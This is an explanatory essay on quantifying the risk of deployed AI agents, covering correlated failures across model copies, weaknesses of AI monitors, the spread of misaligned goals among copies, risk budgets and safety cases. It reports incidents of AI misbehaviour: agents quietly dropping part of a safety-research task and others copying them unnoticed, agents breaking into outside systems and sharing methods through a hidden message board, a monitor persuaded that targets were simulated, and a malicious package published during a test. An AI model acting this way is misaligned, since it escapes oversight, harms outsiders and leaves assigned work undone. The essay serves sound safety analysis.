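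Two identical copies with the same 1 in 500,000 chance of a misaligned action can fail on different days, because they work on different tasks and their outputs are partly random. Copies fail together when a trigger, such as a bad update or a misleading document that they all read, reaches many of them at once.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how similarly copies of a model can behave. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with automatic requests, up to 2.4 million in one run, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Hardly any of those requests would look misaligned on its own, so a per-action score could easily miss the problem. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have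 different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several components fail. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that such failures can defeat redundancy. A backup pump doesn't help if the same flood stops both pumps. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has analysts group components that are similar in design, maintenance or surroundings, because one cause is likely to affect them all. A company's agents would easily qualify as such a group.

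The simplest way to calculate the effect is the *beta-factor model*. If each unit has a chance *q* of failing in a given period, the model attributes a fraction β of that chance to causes that strike every unit at once:

$$q = (1-\beta)\,q + \beta\,q$$

The first term covers failures that happen separately, and the second covers shared ones.

Suppose a company runs a thousand agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. On average, one fails each day. If the agents are independent, ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If β is 10%, separate causes produce an average of 0.9 failures a day, and a shared cause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day. The shared cause makes all thousand agents fail at once, which adds 0.1 to the daily average, so the average is still one failure a day.

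| Shared fraction (β) | Average failures per day | From separate causes | All thousand fail together about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Practically never |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 100,000 days (270 years) |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 days (27 years) |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 2,000 days (5.5 years) |

Correlation between agents' failures changes the probability that many fail together, but not the average number of failures. Each agent's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 in every row, so no per-action or per-agent rate can distinguish a fleet with one bad agent a day from one whose agents could all fail at once.

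The company's records probably won't distinguish them either. With β at 10%, a year has a 96% chance of passing without a shared failure, and the agents would then look slightly safer than they are. Adding agents doesn't help much, because a thousand agents running for 30 days provide 30,000 agent-days of evidence about separate failures but only 30 days about shared ones. By the rule of three, showing that shared failures happen less than once in 10,000 days would take 30,000 days without one, or 82 years.

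A rare, large loss from model B could put the company out of business. Suppose a tenth of its 50 effective incidents a year come from a shared cause that sets off 1,000 incidents at once, and every incident costs $10,000. The expected loss is still $500,000 a year, but about once in 200 years the company would lose $10 million at once, twice its $5 million reserve. The chance of this within ten years is about 5%. If the incidents were independent, the company would practically never have the 500 in one year that it would take to use up the reserve, because it expects only 50.

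The beta-factor model is crude because, as PTC's reliability software help page *Common Cause Failure Models* notes, it leaves out failures that affect more than one member of a group but not all of them. Shared failures among agents will often be of this kind, since a misleading document affects only the agents that read it. For the same β, shared failures that affect fewer agents must happen more often. If each one hit 100 agents instead of 1,000, one would occur about every 1,000 days. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from decades of failure records, but a company with a year of agent logs can't, so it should try several values and check whether it could tolerate the result.

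### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using different models may not prevent shared failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often when wrong if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after allowing for company and architecture, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

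Kim and colleagues started from questions that both models had got wrong, so those percentages don't show how often models go wrong together. Kohli measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), using nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

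The value of a panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is roughly that of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. These were sentences that people often disagree about, but most of the panel's shortfall remained after Kohli allowed for difficulty.

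*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. It also reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of a model that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The errors of copies with identical weights would presumably be even more correlated.

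### Why an agent's and a monitor's failure rates don't simply multiply

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another, and it is tempting to multiply the two failure rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the correct formula for the chance that both accept something false:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

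Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% for the agent and 5% for the monitor, independent models would both be wrong 0.5% of the time. If the monitor erred only when the agent did, both would be wrong 5% of the time. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for models' text answers, both would be wrong 2.1% of the time. The monitor would then miss about 21% of the agent's errors instead of 5%. If model B takes 100 high-access misaligned actions a year and nothing else stops them, there would be about 21 effective incidents instead of 5.

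The correlation coefficient can be misleading for rare failures. Suppose model B could take a misaligned action at every step, does so once in 500,000 steps, and has a monitor that would approve 5% of such actions. The correlation can then be at most about 0.006, and at that value the monitor approves every misaligned action that model B takes. The company could find a correlation close to zero and still have a useless monitor. It would learn more by checking how many of the agent's own misaligned actions the monitor catches. Planted examples may be easier to catch, because the monitor may share the reasoning behind the agent's real failures, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when it accepted Mythos 5's argument that its targets were simulated.

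A monitor from a different model family helps less than one might hope. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose slightly. Differences in accuracy mattered more, so a company should not accept a much weaker monitor just because another developer made it. However, these experiments used claims with known answers, and errors about facts may coincide more or less often than errors about whether an action is acceptable.

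### Whether misaligned motives can spread after release

Copies of a model can also spread a failure to one another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with mostly benign motives at release could become widely misaligned in use. In its example, a few copies adopt a misaligned goal because someone has given them an unusually ambitious real-world task, which testers never tried. A copy with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to pass it on, since the goal is more likely to be achieved if more copies pursue it. The copy could spread the goal through shared code, memory files, other agents' instructions or the internet. It might also tamper with the servers that run the model.

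A model that became misaligned only after testing would not have to deceive its testers, as one misaligned from the start would, because there would be no misalignment for them to find. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers, but still quite unlikely with current models, which are not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning.

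If the argument is right, the rate a company measured before release no longer applies to its fleet. Suppose 1% of model B's actions come from copies with an acquired goal that makes them misbehave once in 1,000 actions. The overall rate rises from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 83,000, so the company should expect 12,000 misaligned actions a year instead of 2,000.

How far a goal spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy passes it to, as with an infectious disease. If the average is 0.8, one affected copy leads to a total of five, including itself. If it is 0.95, the total is twenty, and above 1 the goal can keep spreading until someone intervenes. This average depends on shared memory and monitoring as well as on the model, so tests of single runs can't measure it.

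In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave several reasons to expect limited spread between copies. Copies would have to communicate through text that people or automatic monitors can read. If unusual information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, someone would probably notice. A first attempt might also fail and reveal the problem. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, a post by a researcher working with UK AISI staff, accepts that the channels are observable but replies that nobody monitors all of them, and that cost, privacy and security concerns may prevent anyone from doing so.

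Redwood Research thinks the absence of such spread in earlier deployments is a reasonable sign that it is unlikely with a slightly more capable model, but only while the new deployment resembles the old ones, because the abilities missing so far are the ones that are improving. It also doesn't expect early, clumsy attempts to give a reliable warning, since a misaligned copy without a good opportunity might not try.

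The evidence so far shows that behavior can spread, but not that ambitious hidden goals can. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a period. Redwood Research cites this as a trait that spread during deployment, and it was alarming but not hidden. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in cybersecurity tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents in separate runs shared methods through an improvised message board. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that one agent justified continuing the attack by saying that its peers were doing it. But he thinks the agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

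*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested the process more directly. The researchers gave one agent a misaligned goal that it couldn't carry out in its current session, then let an ordinary agent read the first agent's saved notes in a later session. Across 11 models, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs. When the first agent's instructions described only its values and left it to form the goal, the rate was 18%. These rates are high, but the researchers created the misalignment themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a first case would arise on its own.

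In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) evolved ideas designed to spread among agents. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and more capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions. The researchers judged the risk real but limited for now. UK AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. It also tested whether models continue sabotage already under way, and said those results "warrant close attention". Mythos Preview did well on the first kind of test but worse than its predecessors on the second.

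The most useful case for judging per-action scores comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and the behavior that spread in it was arguably well-meant. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes how an agent doing safety research became uneasy about part of its task, stopped doing that part and recorded the decision in a shared notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automatic scores stayed normal, and nobody noticed for three days, until someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook. The change had spread through text that anyone could read, as Anthropic assumes in its argument, but nobody had been checking that text.

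### One fix for every copy

Shared weights also make problems easier to correct. A company can change a thousand copies of a model with one update, whereas it would have to retrain a thousand careless employees individually. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to the spreading ideas, and a company could add such a warning to every agent at once. If someone notices and understands a failure in one copy, the company can use that knowledge to protect all the others.

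Training can make more lasting changes. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind its cybersecurity incidents had become less common across its released models, and it credits updated training, although it could not identify a single root cause. It also acknowledged that it never evaluated how well its post-incident investigations find effective remedies, and that they may miss subtler misalignment. In EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, the share of uncooperative AI labor depends on how much misbehavior developers can detect and how fast they correct it.

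An update to the weights doesn't remove memory files or code that the agents have already written. Deleting them without changing the model may not work either. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without realizing it was there, and the agents eventually set it up again.

A fix applied to every copy at once can itself cause a shared failure. A company can limit this risk by updating 50 of its thousand agents first and waiting a few days before updating the rest. If the update has an obvious flaw, 50 agents fail instead of a thousand. A staged update won't catch a flaw with a rare trigger, so the company also needs a way to pause every agent quickly. If harm builds up steadily during a shared failure, stopping the agents after an hour instead of a day prevents about 96% of the harm.

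## Choosing a denominator and a limit

Once the company has estimated how much harm a deployment will do, including harm from shared failures, it still has to decide what to measure that harm against and how much of it to tolerate.

In the version of the example where model B has wider access and weaker oversight, model A causes 1 effective incident a year and B causes 50. We also assume that A saves the company 25 cents per run and B saves 50 cents, because B does bigger tasks. The company had 4 million customers when it used A and has 10 million now, and each incident harms one customer.

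| Effective incidents per | Model A | Model B | B compared with A | What the figure helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 20 million | 2.5 times | Whether to let an agent take another step unchecked |
| Run | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times | Whether to give an agent a task |
| $1 million saved | 4 | 20 | 5 times | Whether the work is worth its risk |
| Customer per year | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 200,000 | 20 times | Whether any one person bears too much risk |
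| Year of the whole deployment | 1 | 50 | 50 times | Whether the company and everyone else can tolerate the total |

The company could truthfully report that risk had risen 2.5-fold, that it had risen 50-fold, or that its new model was five times better by the per-action alignment score. Readers of a claim about risk should therefore check that its denominator fits the decision they are making.

### Individual and societal risk

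Safety regulators distinguish *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person comes to harm in a year, from *societal risk*, the risk to the whole population, especially of a single event that harms many people. If a company doubles both its customers and its incidents, each customer is as safe as before, but twice as many people get hurt.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets limits on an individual's annual risk of death for both workers and the public. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is generally unacceptable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. People may tolerate risks between these levels for their benefits if whoever creates the risks keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

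These limits are not targets, and most industries were already far below the limit for workers. In 1999–2000, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for British construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for service workers. An average risk can also be low while some people face a much higher one. The public's average risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or poisoning was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants were in more danger than average. An AI deployment could have the same problem if most of its incidents affected a few customers whose accounts the agents could change.

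HSE proposes a limit for societal risk on an F–N curve, the exceedance curve for deaths. It would treat an accident that kills at least 50 people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. HSE based this limit on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which government ministers had judged barely tolerable after improvements. It warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so a company has no good reason to copy it for AI agents.

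The company can still draw a similar line for its own losses. Suppose it tolerates losses of $100,000 or more once a year, and lowers the tolerable frequency tenfold for each tenfold increase in the loss. Model B is expected to cause a loss of at least $100,000 once in two years, which is within the limit. But the limit for losses of $7.3 million or more is once in 73 years, and B is expected to cause one every 20 years, so it fails because of its rarest incidents. A company more averse to large losses could make the line steeper.

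### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even after it has met a limit. Risk specialists call this rule *ALARP*, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its test of what is reasonably practicable from Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Under that test, a company may refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change its principles for deciding which risks are tolerable.

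Suppose limiting payments and keeping better backups would cost the company $400,000 a year. With model B, these measures would save $360,000 a year in expected losses. They would narrowly fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would still require them because their cost is only slightly more than their benefit. With model A, they would save $7,200 a year and cost more than fifty times that, so the company could reasonably decline.

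The growth in exposure has therefore raised the standard of care, even though B has a better alignment score. A company that reviewed its safeguards only when a score got worse would miss this change.

Some precautions don't depend on exposure. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, HSE expects the guard to be there however briefly anyone uses the machine. Sealing the network before testing whether an agent can hack should probably be treated the same way.

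### Limits per demand and per hour

Engineers often have to turn a tolerable amount of harm into a requirement for one component. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026) that many engineers in the 1980s doubted that software could be trusted with this work, partly because its faults could stay hidden until specific conditions triggered them. The standard, first published in 1998, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs).

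| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

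The equipment maker PR electronics puts the boundary between the two columns at one demand a year. For rare demands, as the automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, the required reliability follows from how often the system has to act and how often a hazardous event is tolerable:

$$\text{allowed chance of failure per demand} = \frac{\text{tolerable hazardous events per year}}{\text{demands per year}}$$

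Suppose a burst tank is tolerable once in 10,000 years and the pressure gets too high once in 20 years. The valve can then fail on at most 1 demand in 500, which is SIL 2. If the plant changes its process and the pressure gets too high every two years, the valve can fail on at most 1 demand in 5,000, which is SIL 3. A valve that met the old limit may not meet the new one.

A company could use this method for agents, but should be careful about borrowing the numbers. Engineers often apply these levels to equipment that protects lives, and a $10,000 loss doesn't call for the same reliability. Lundteigen points out that reliability calculations can't always include systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design or software rather than wear. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how people design, test and maintain the system. A model's tendency to misbehave comes from its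 training, so it resembles a systematic fault more than a worn-out part.

Aviation regulators expect any single failure condition that could cause a catastrophe to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from a limit on all such failures combined. Experience had suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these due to failures of the aircraft's own systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the one-in-ten-million limit equally among them.

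The result is still a rate. If all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such accident a year. If it flew 20 million hours, it would average two, even though every aircraft still met the standard.

### More flights at the same accident rate

By the 1990s, the US aviation industry was worried about this effect. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation at 0.3 per million departures. The rate had fallen sharply between 1950 and 1970 but had then stayed low and flat for two decades. Meanwhile, the number of passengers had passed half a billion a year, and the government expected more than 800 million by 2007. The commission warned that unless the rate fell, accidents would increase with traffic. It cited a Boeing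 projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later estimated that the United States could have nine fatal commercial accidents a year by 2007, up from an average of six from 1994 to 1996, if flight hours grew as expected and the accident rate didn't improve. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the industry feared that the growing number of accidents would alarm the public even if flying was no more dangerous per flight.

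The Gore Commission asked government and industry to cut the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. GAO forecast that traffic would grow by half, so cutting the rate by one third would have kept the number of accidents at six a year, and meeting the commission's goal would have reduced it to about two. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported at the end of the ten years that the rate had fallen by about 65%. This missed the goal, but with the forecast traffic it would still have meant about three accidents a year, compared with nine at the original rate.

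In aviation, the accident rate fell faster than traffic grew, but traffic was growing by only about half in a decade. Model B takes twenty times as many actions as model A, so a fivefold improvement in its rate is far too small to offset the increase. The commission took traffic growth into account when it chose its target. AI developers could do the same by forecasting how much people will use a new model and working out how low its rate needs to be.

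### Working back from a risk budget

A *risk budget* does this calculation for one deployment. The company first decides how many effective incidents a year it can tolerate, *K*, and then finds the highest rate of misaligned actions that stays within that number:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{K}{N \times a \times u}$$

The other factors are the same as in the formula for expected harm. Suppose the company tolerates 10 effective incidents a year.

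| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year (*N*) | 50 million | 1 billion |
| Share with high access (*a*) | 1% | 5% |
| Share not stopped (*u*) | 20% | 50% |
| Highest tolerable rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Actual rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Result | Passes, with a tenfold margin | Fails, by a factor of five |

If the company had kept the limit it calculated for model A, 1 in 10,000, model B would have passed at one-fiftieth of the limit while causing 50 incidents a year. A fixed limit on the per-action rate goes out of date whenever exposure changes, so the company needs to recalculate the limit each time it expands access, relaxes oversight or gives its agents more work.

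To bring B within the budget, the company could reduce any one factor to a fifth of its current value. It could limit B to 200 million actions a year, reduce the high-access share from 5% to 1%, or improve oversight so that only 10% of high-access misaligned actions get through. It could also wait for a model with a rate of 1 in 2.5 million, but by the rule of three, showing that a model had reached that rate would take 7.5 million actions without a misaligned one.

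Even with a budget of 10 *expected* incidents a year, the company has about a 42% chance of exceeding 10 in a given year if incidents are independent. To be 95% sure of staying at or below 10, it would have to aim for about 6.2 expected incidents, which would lower B's limit to roughly 1 in 4 million actions. Failures with a common cause would make bad years worse.

The company also has to decide what the budget covers. If each of its ten departments has a budget of 10 incidents, the company is tolerating 100. HSE closes a similar loophole by assessing a major industrial activity as a whole, for example by counting all the chemical plants and stores that one company controls at a location. A model's developer can look across all its customers. A hundred of them could each stay within a budget of 10 while the model caused 1,000 incidents a year in total.

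### Whether more good can justify more harm

The best reason to doubt the risk budget is that it leaves out the benefits of the work. Model B's runs save the company $2.5 million a year, or $2 million after subtracting $500,000 in expected losses. Model A's runs saved $250,000, or $240,000 after subtracting $10,000 in expected losses. A limit that made the company go back to A would prevent $490,000 in expected losses but give up $2.25 million in savings.

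The objection is even stronger if agents replace people who would cause more incidents. Suppose employees would cause one comparable incident in every 25,000 tasks. If they did all 5 million of B's tasks, they would cause 200 incidents a year, compared with B's 50. A budget of 10 incidents a year would keep the company from using B and leave its customers with four times as much harm as B would cause.

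This argument depends on how much human work B replaces. If it replaces 1 million tasks and the other 4 million are new, people would have caused only 40 incidents. B's 50 would then be an increase, though the company would also benefit from 4 million extra tasks.

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes perhaps the best comparison with human work. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas.

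| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over the same distance. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the benchmark, and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

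To make the comparison fair, the benchmark uses police records from the same areas, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For the any-injury comparison, it also adjusts for the roughly 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The units also have to match. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crashes per mile with the 200-mile figure would make it look twice as dangerous as an equally good human driver. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both robotaxis and human drivers.

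Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow, so some differences in driving conditions remain. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, which limits what the results show about driving elsewhere. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers. That makes it the right benchmark for judging whether Waymo improves on current driving, but it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver.

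IIHS, a US road safety institute, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies, because they report their crashes but not their miles.

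Waymo advises readers to look at rates instead of counts, because the number of crashes will grow as its cars drive more. Rates are good for judging whether its cars drive better than people, but whether roads become safer also depends on what passengers would have done without a robotaxi. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about 18% of the human benchmark, so if more than 18% of its miles replace ordinary human driving, the total number of injury crashes should fall. If nearly all its passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, the total would rise. An AI company that compares its agents with human workers also has to estimate how much of the agents' work replaces human work, and agents probably do a lot more work that nobody would otherwise have done.

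### Where a comparison of benefits fails

Most companies have no human benchmark for agents. They may log every command an agent runs but have no record of how often employees work around a permission or claim to have checked something they didn't. A direct comparison could make agents look worse only because their failures are easier to find, just as robotaxis would look worse if human drivers' unreported crashes weren't counted. A company could create a benchmark by having people do a sample of the agent's tasks with the same logging. This wouldn't help with work that people have never done, such as searching millions of files for security flaws overnight. Even a good benchmark for the average failure rate would miss the risk of a thousand copies of an agent failing together, which a thousand employees are much less likely to do.

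An agent's work may also harm people who don't benefit from it. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test, 15 outside systems ran it, and their owners gained nothing from the test. HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects a similar concern about imposing risks on others. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, says that when people may impose such risks is a question of fundamental moral importance. He accepts that cost-benefit methods can show how to reduce more risk with the same resources, but argues that their current forms are inadequate. Waymo's case is easier because pedestrians and cyclists appear to be safer too. A company whose agents endanger outsiders should count the outsiders' losses separately from its own savings, because otherwise a large enough gain for the company could justify almost any harm to them.

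HSE's framework combines the two approaches. It rules out risks above an upper limit whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below that limit, it weighs costs against benefits to determine how much further to reduce the risk. HSE acknowledges that fixed limits can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and to precautions that cost far more than they are worth. But a pure cost-benefit test sets no upper bound on risk, and HSE believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are.

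Irreversible losses are the clearest case for an upper limit. Model B earns the company $2 million a year on average, after losses, but bankruptcy would end those gains. If the company spends its savings as they come in and never adds to its $5 million reserve, it has a 39% chance of bankruptcy within ten years. The payment limits and better backups would reduce its average net gain by only about $40,000 a year, and no single incident could then bankrupt it.

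## Reporting the result in a safety case

Model B exceeds the company's limits at the planned exposure. The directors, customers and regulators who have to act on this result did not do the calculations, so they need it in a form they can check. Engineers in several industries present such results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

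In the earlier example, a valve protects a tank from high pressure and may fail on at most 1 demand in 500. The *claim* is that the tank will burst no more than once in 10,000 years. The *evidence* is the valve's test record, and the *argument* uses the number of demands to connect that record to the claim. The *stated setting* is a plant where the pressure gets too high no more than once in 20 years. If the pressure starts to get too high more often than that, the case no longer holds, even though the valve is as reliable as before.

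Britain has relied on safety cases for decades. Its nuclear regulator makes them a condition of an operator's licence. Offshore operators have needed them since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended them. Railway operators needed them from 1994 until 2006, when safety certificates replaced them, and the European standard for railway signalling still requires suppliers to write one. An offshore operator has to review its case at least every five years, and the regulator must accept any revision that makes a material change before it takes effect. Under a similar rule, giving a company's AI agents twenty times as much work would probably count as a material change.

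### Proposals for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that an advanced AI system is safe: the system can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries, outside controls would stop it, it could cause one but wouldn't, and credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. In the formula for expected harm, the first argument mostly limits *L*, the second limits *u* and the third limits *r*. None directly limits the number of actions. But Clymer and colleagues also ask developers to assess the whole deployment after assessing its individual systems, because many copies together can do harm that one can't.

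*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope as a component of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is the natural place to report exposure.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities to an argument that a model couldn't help much with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, though the attempt improved the argument. Part of the difficulty is that doubts accumulate. If a case needs five independent claims to be true, and its authors are 95% sure of each, they should be only 77% sure of all five.

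A safety case can also go out of date between reviews. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking claims to indicators that the developer measures during use, so that a bad reading prompts a revision. For an agent, these indicators should include exposure.

### Making exposure part of the claim

"Model B is acceptably safe" is a poor claim because no change in the deployment could make it false before someone gets hurt. A better claim would include a condition that anyone with the logs can check: "With its present permissions and checks, model B will cause no more than 10 effective incidents a year, as long as it takes no more than 4.7 million high-access actions a year."

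The 4.7 million limit comes from trial evidence. Suppose the company had people review 5 million high-access actions in a trial, and they found 10 misaligned ones, of which 5 took effect before anything stopped them. At that rate, the 50 million high-access actions planned for next year would cause 50 effective incidents, as in the earlier example. But five is a small count, and the trial may have had unusually few incidents by chance. The highest average that would still produce five or fewer incidents 5% of the time is about 10.5, so the 95% upper bound is 10.5 incidents per 5 million high-access actions, or 105 a year at the planned volume. To stay within 10 incidents a year even at that bound, the company has to keep below about 4.7 million high-access actions a year.

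### A one-page report for model B

The company's report on the planned deployment could look like this.

*Model B in the company's own agent system: plan for the next 12 months*

| Kind of action | Access | Actions | No person approves | Expected misaligned actions | Expected effective incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary files | Low | 600 million | 570 million | 1,200 | Not counted |
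| Editing files in its own workspace | Low | 350 million | 280 million | 700 | Not counted |
| Changing shared or live systems | High | 42 million | 21 million | 84 | 42 |
| Sending emails, making payments, deleting data that has no backup | High | 8 million | 1.6 million | 16 | 8 |
| Total | | 1 billion | 873 million | 2,000 | 50 |

| Result | Best estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned-action rate at high access | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 295,000 |
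| Effective incidents a year | 50 | 105 |
| Expected loss a year, at $10,000 per incident | $500,000 | $1.05 million |
| Chance within a year of a loss of $7.3 million or more | 5% | 10% |
| Limit of 10 effective incidents a year | Fails | Fails |
| Effective incidents compared with model A | 50 times as many | |

Assumptions:

- The reviewers recognized every misaligned action they saw. If they missed half, all the frequencies double.
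- Next year's tasks will resemble the trial's, and model B did not behave better because it suspected a trial.
- Low-access actions misbehave at the same rate and do no harm.
- One effective incident in 1,000 costs $7.3 million. This is a judgment, because nobody has seen such a loss. If the share were 1 in 200, the chance of one within a year would be 22%.
- Incidents happen independently. A shared cause could produce a single loss larger than the company's $5 million reserve.

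Decision and expiry:

- Model B may take up to 4.7 million high-access actions a year. With 5% of its actions at high access, that allows 94 million actions in total. At the full billion, no more than 0.47% could have high access.
- The approval expires if high-access actions pass 390,000 in any month, if agents get a new kind of permission, if anyone changes the model, its instructions or its checks, or after 12 months.

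The best estimates alone would have allowed 200 million actions a year. The cap is less than half of that because the trial was small. If the company reviewed ten times as many actions and found the same rates, it could raise the cap on high-access actions to about 7.9 million, but improving oversight would help more.

### How AI companies report risk now

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and produced 60 pages on nine pathways to catastrophe. He found that current models could already do quite frightening things if nobody monitored them. Working on a real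 deployment also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The report's evidence ran mostly to August 20 (Anthropic, 2025), so it was ten weeks old on publication, which is a long time for a deployment that is growing quickly.

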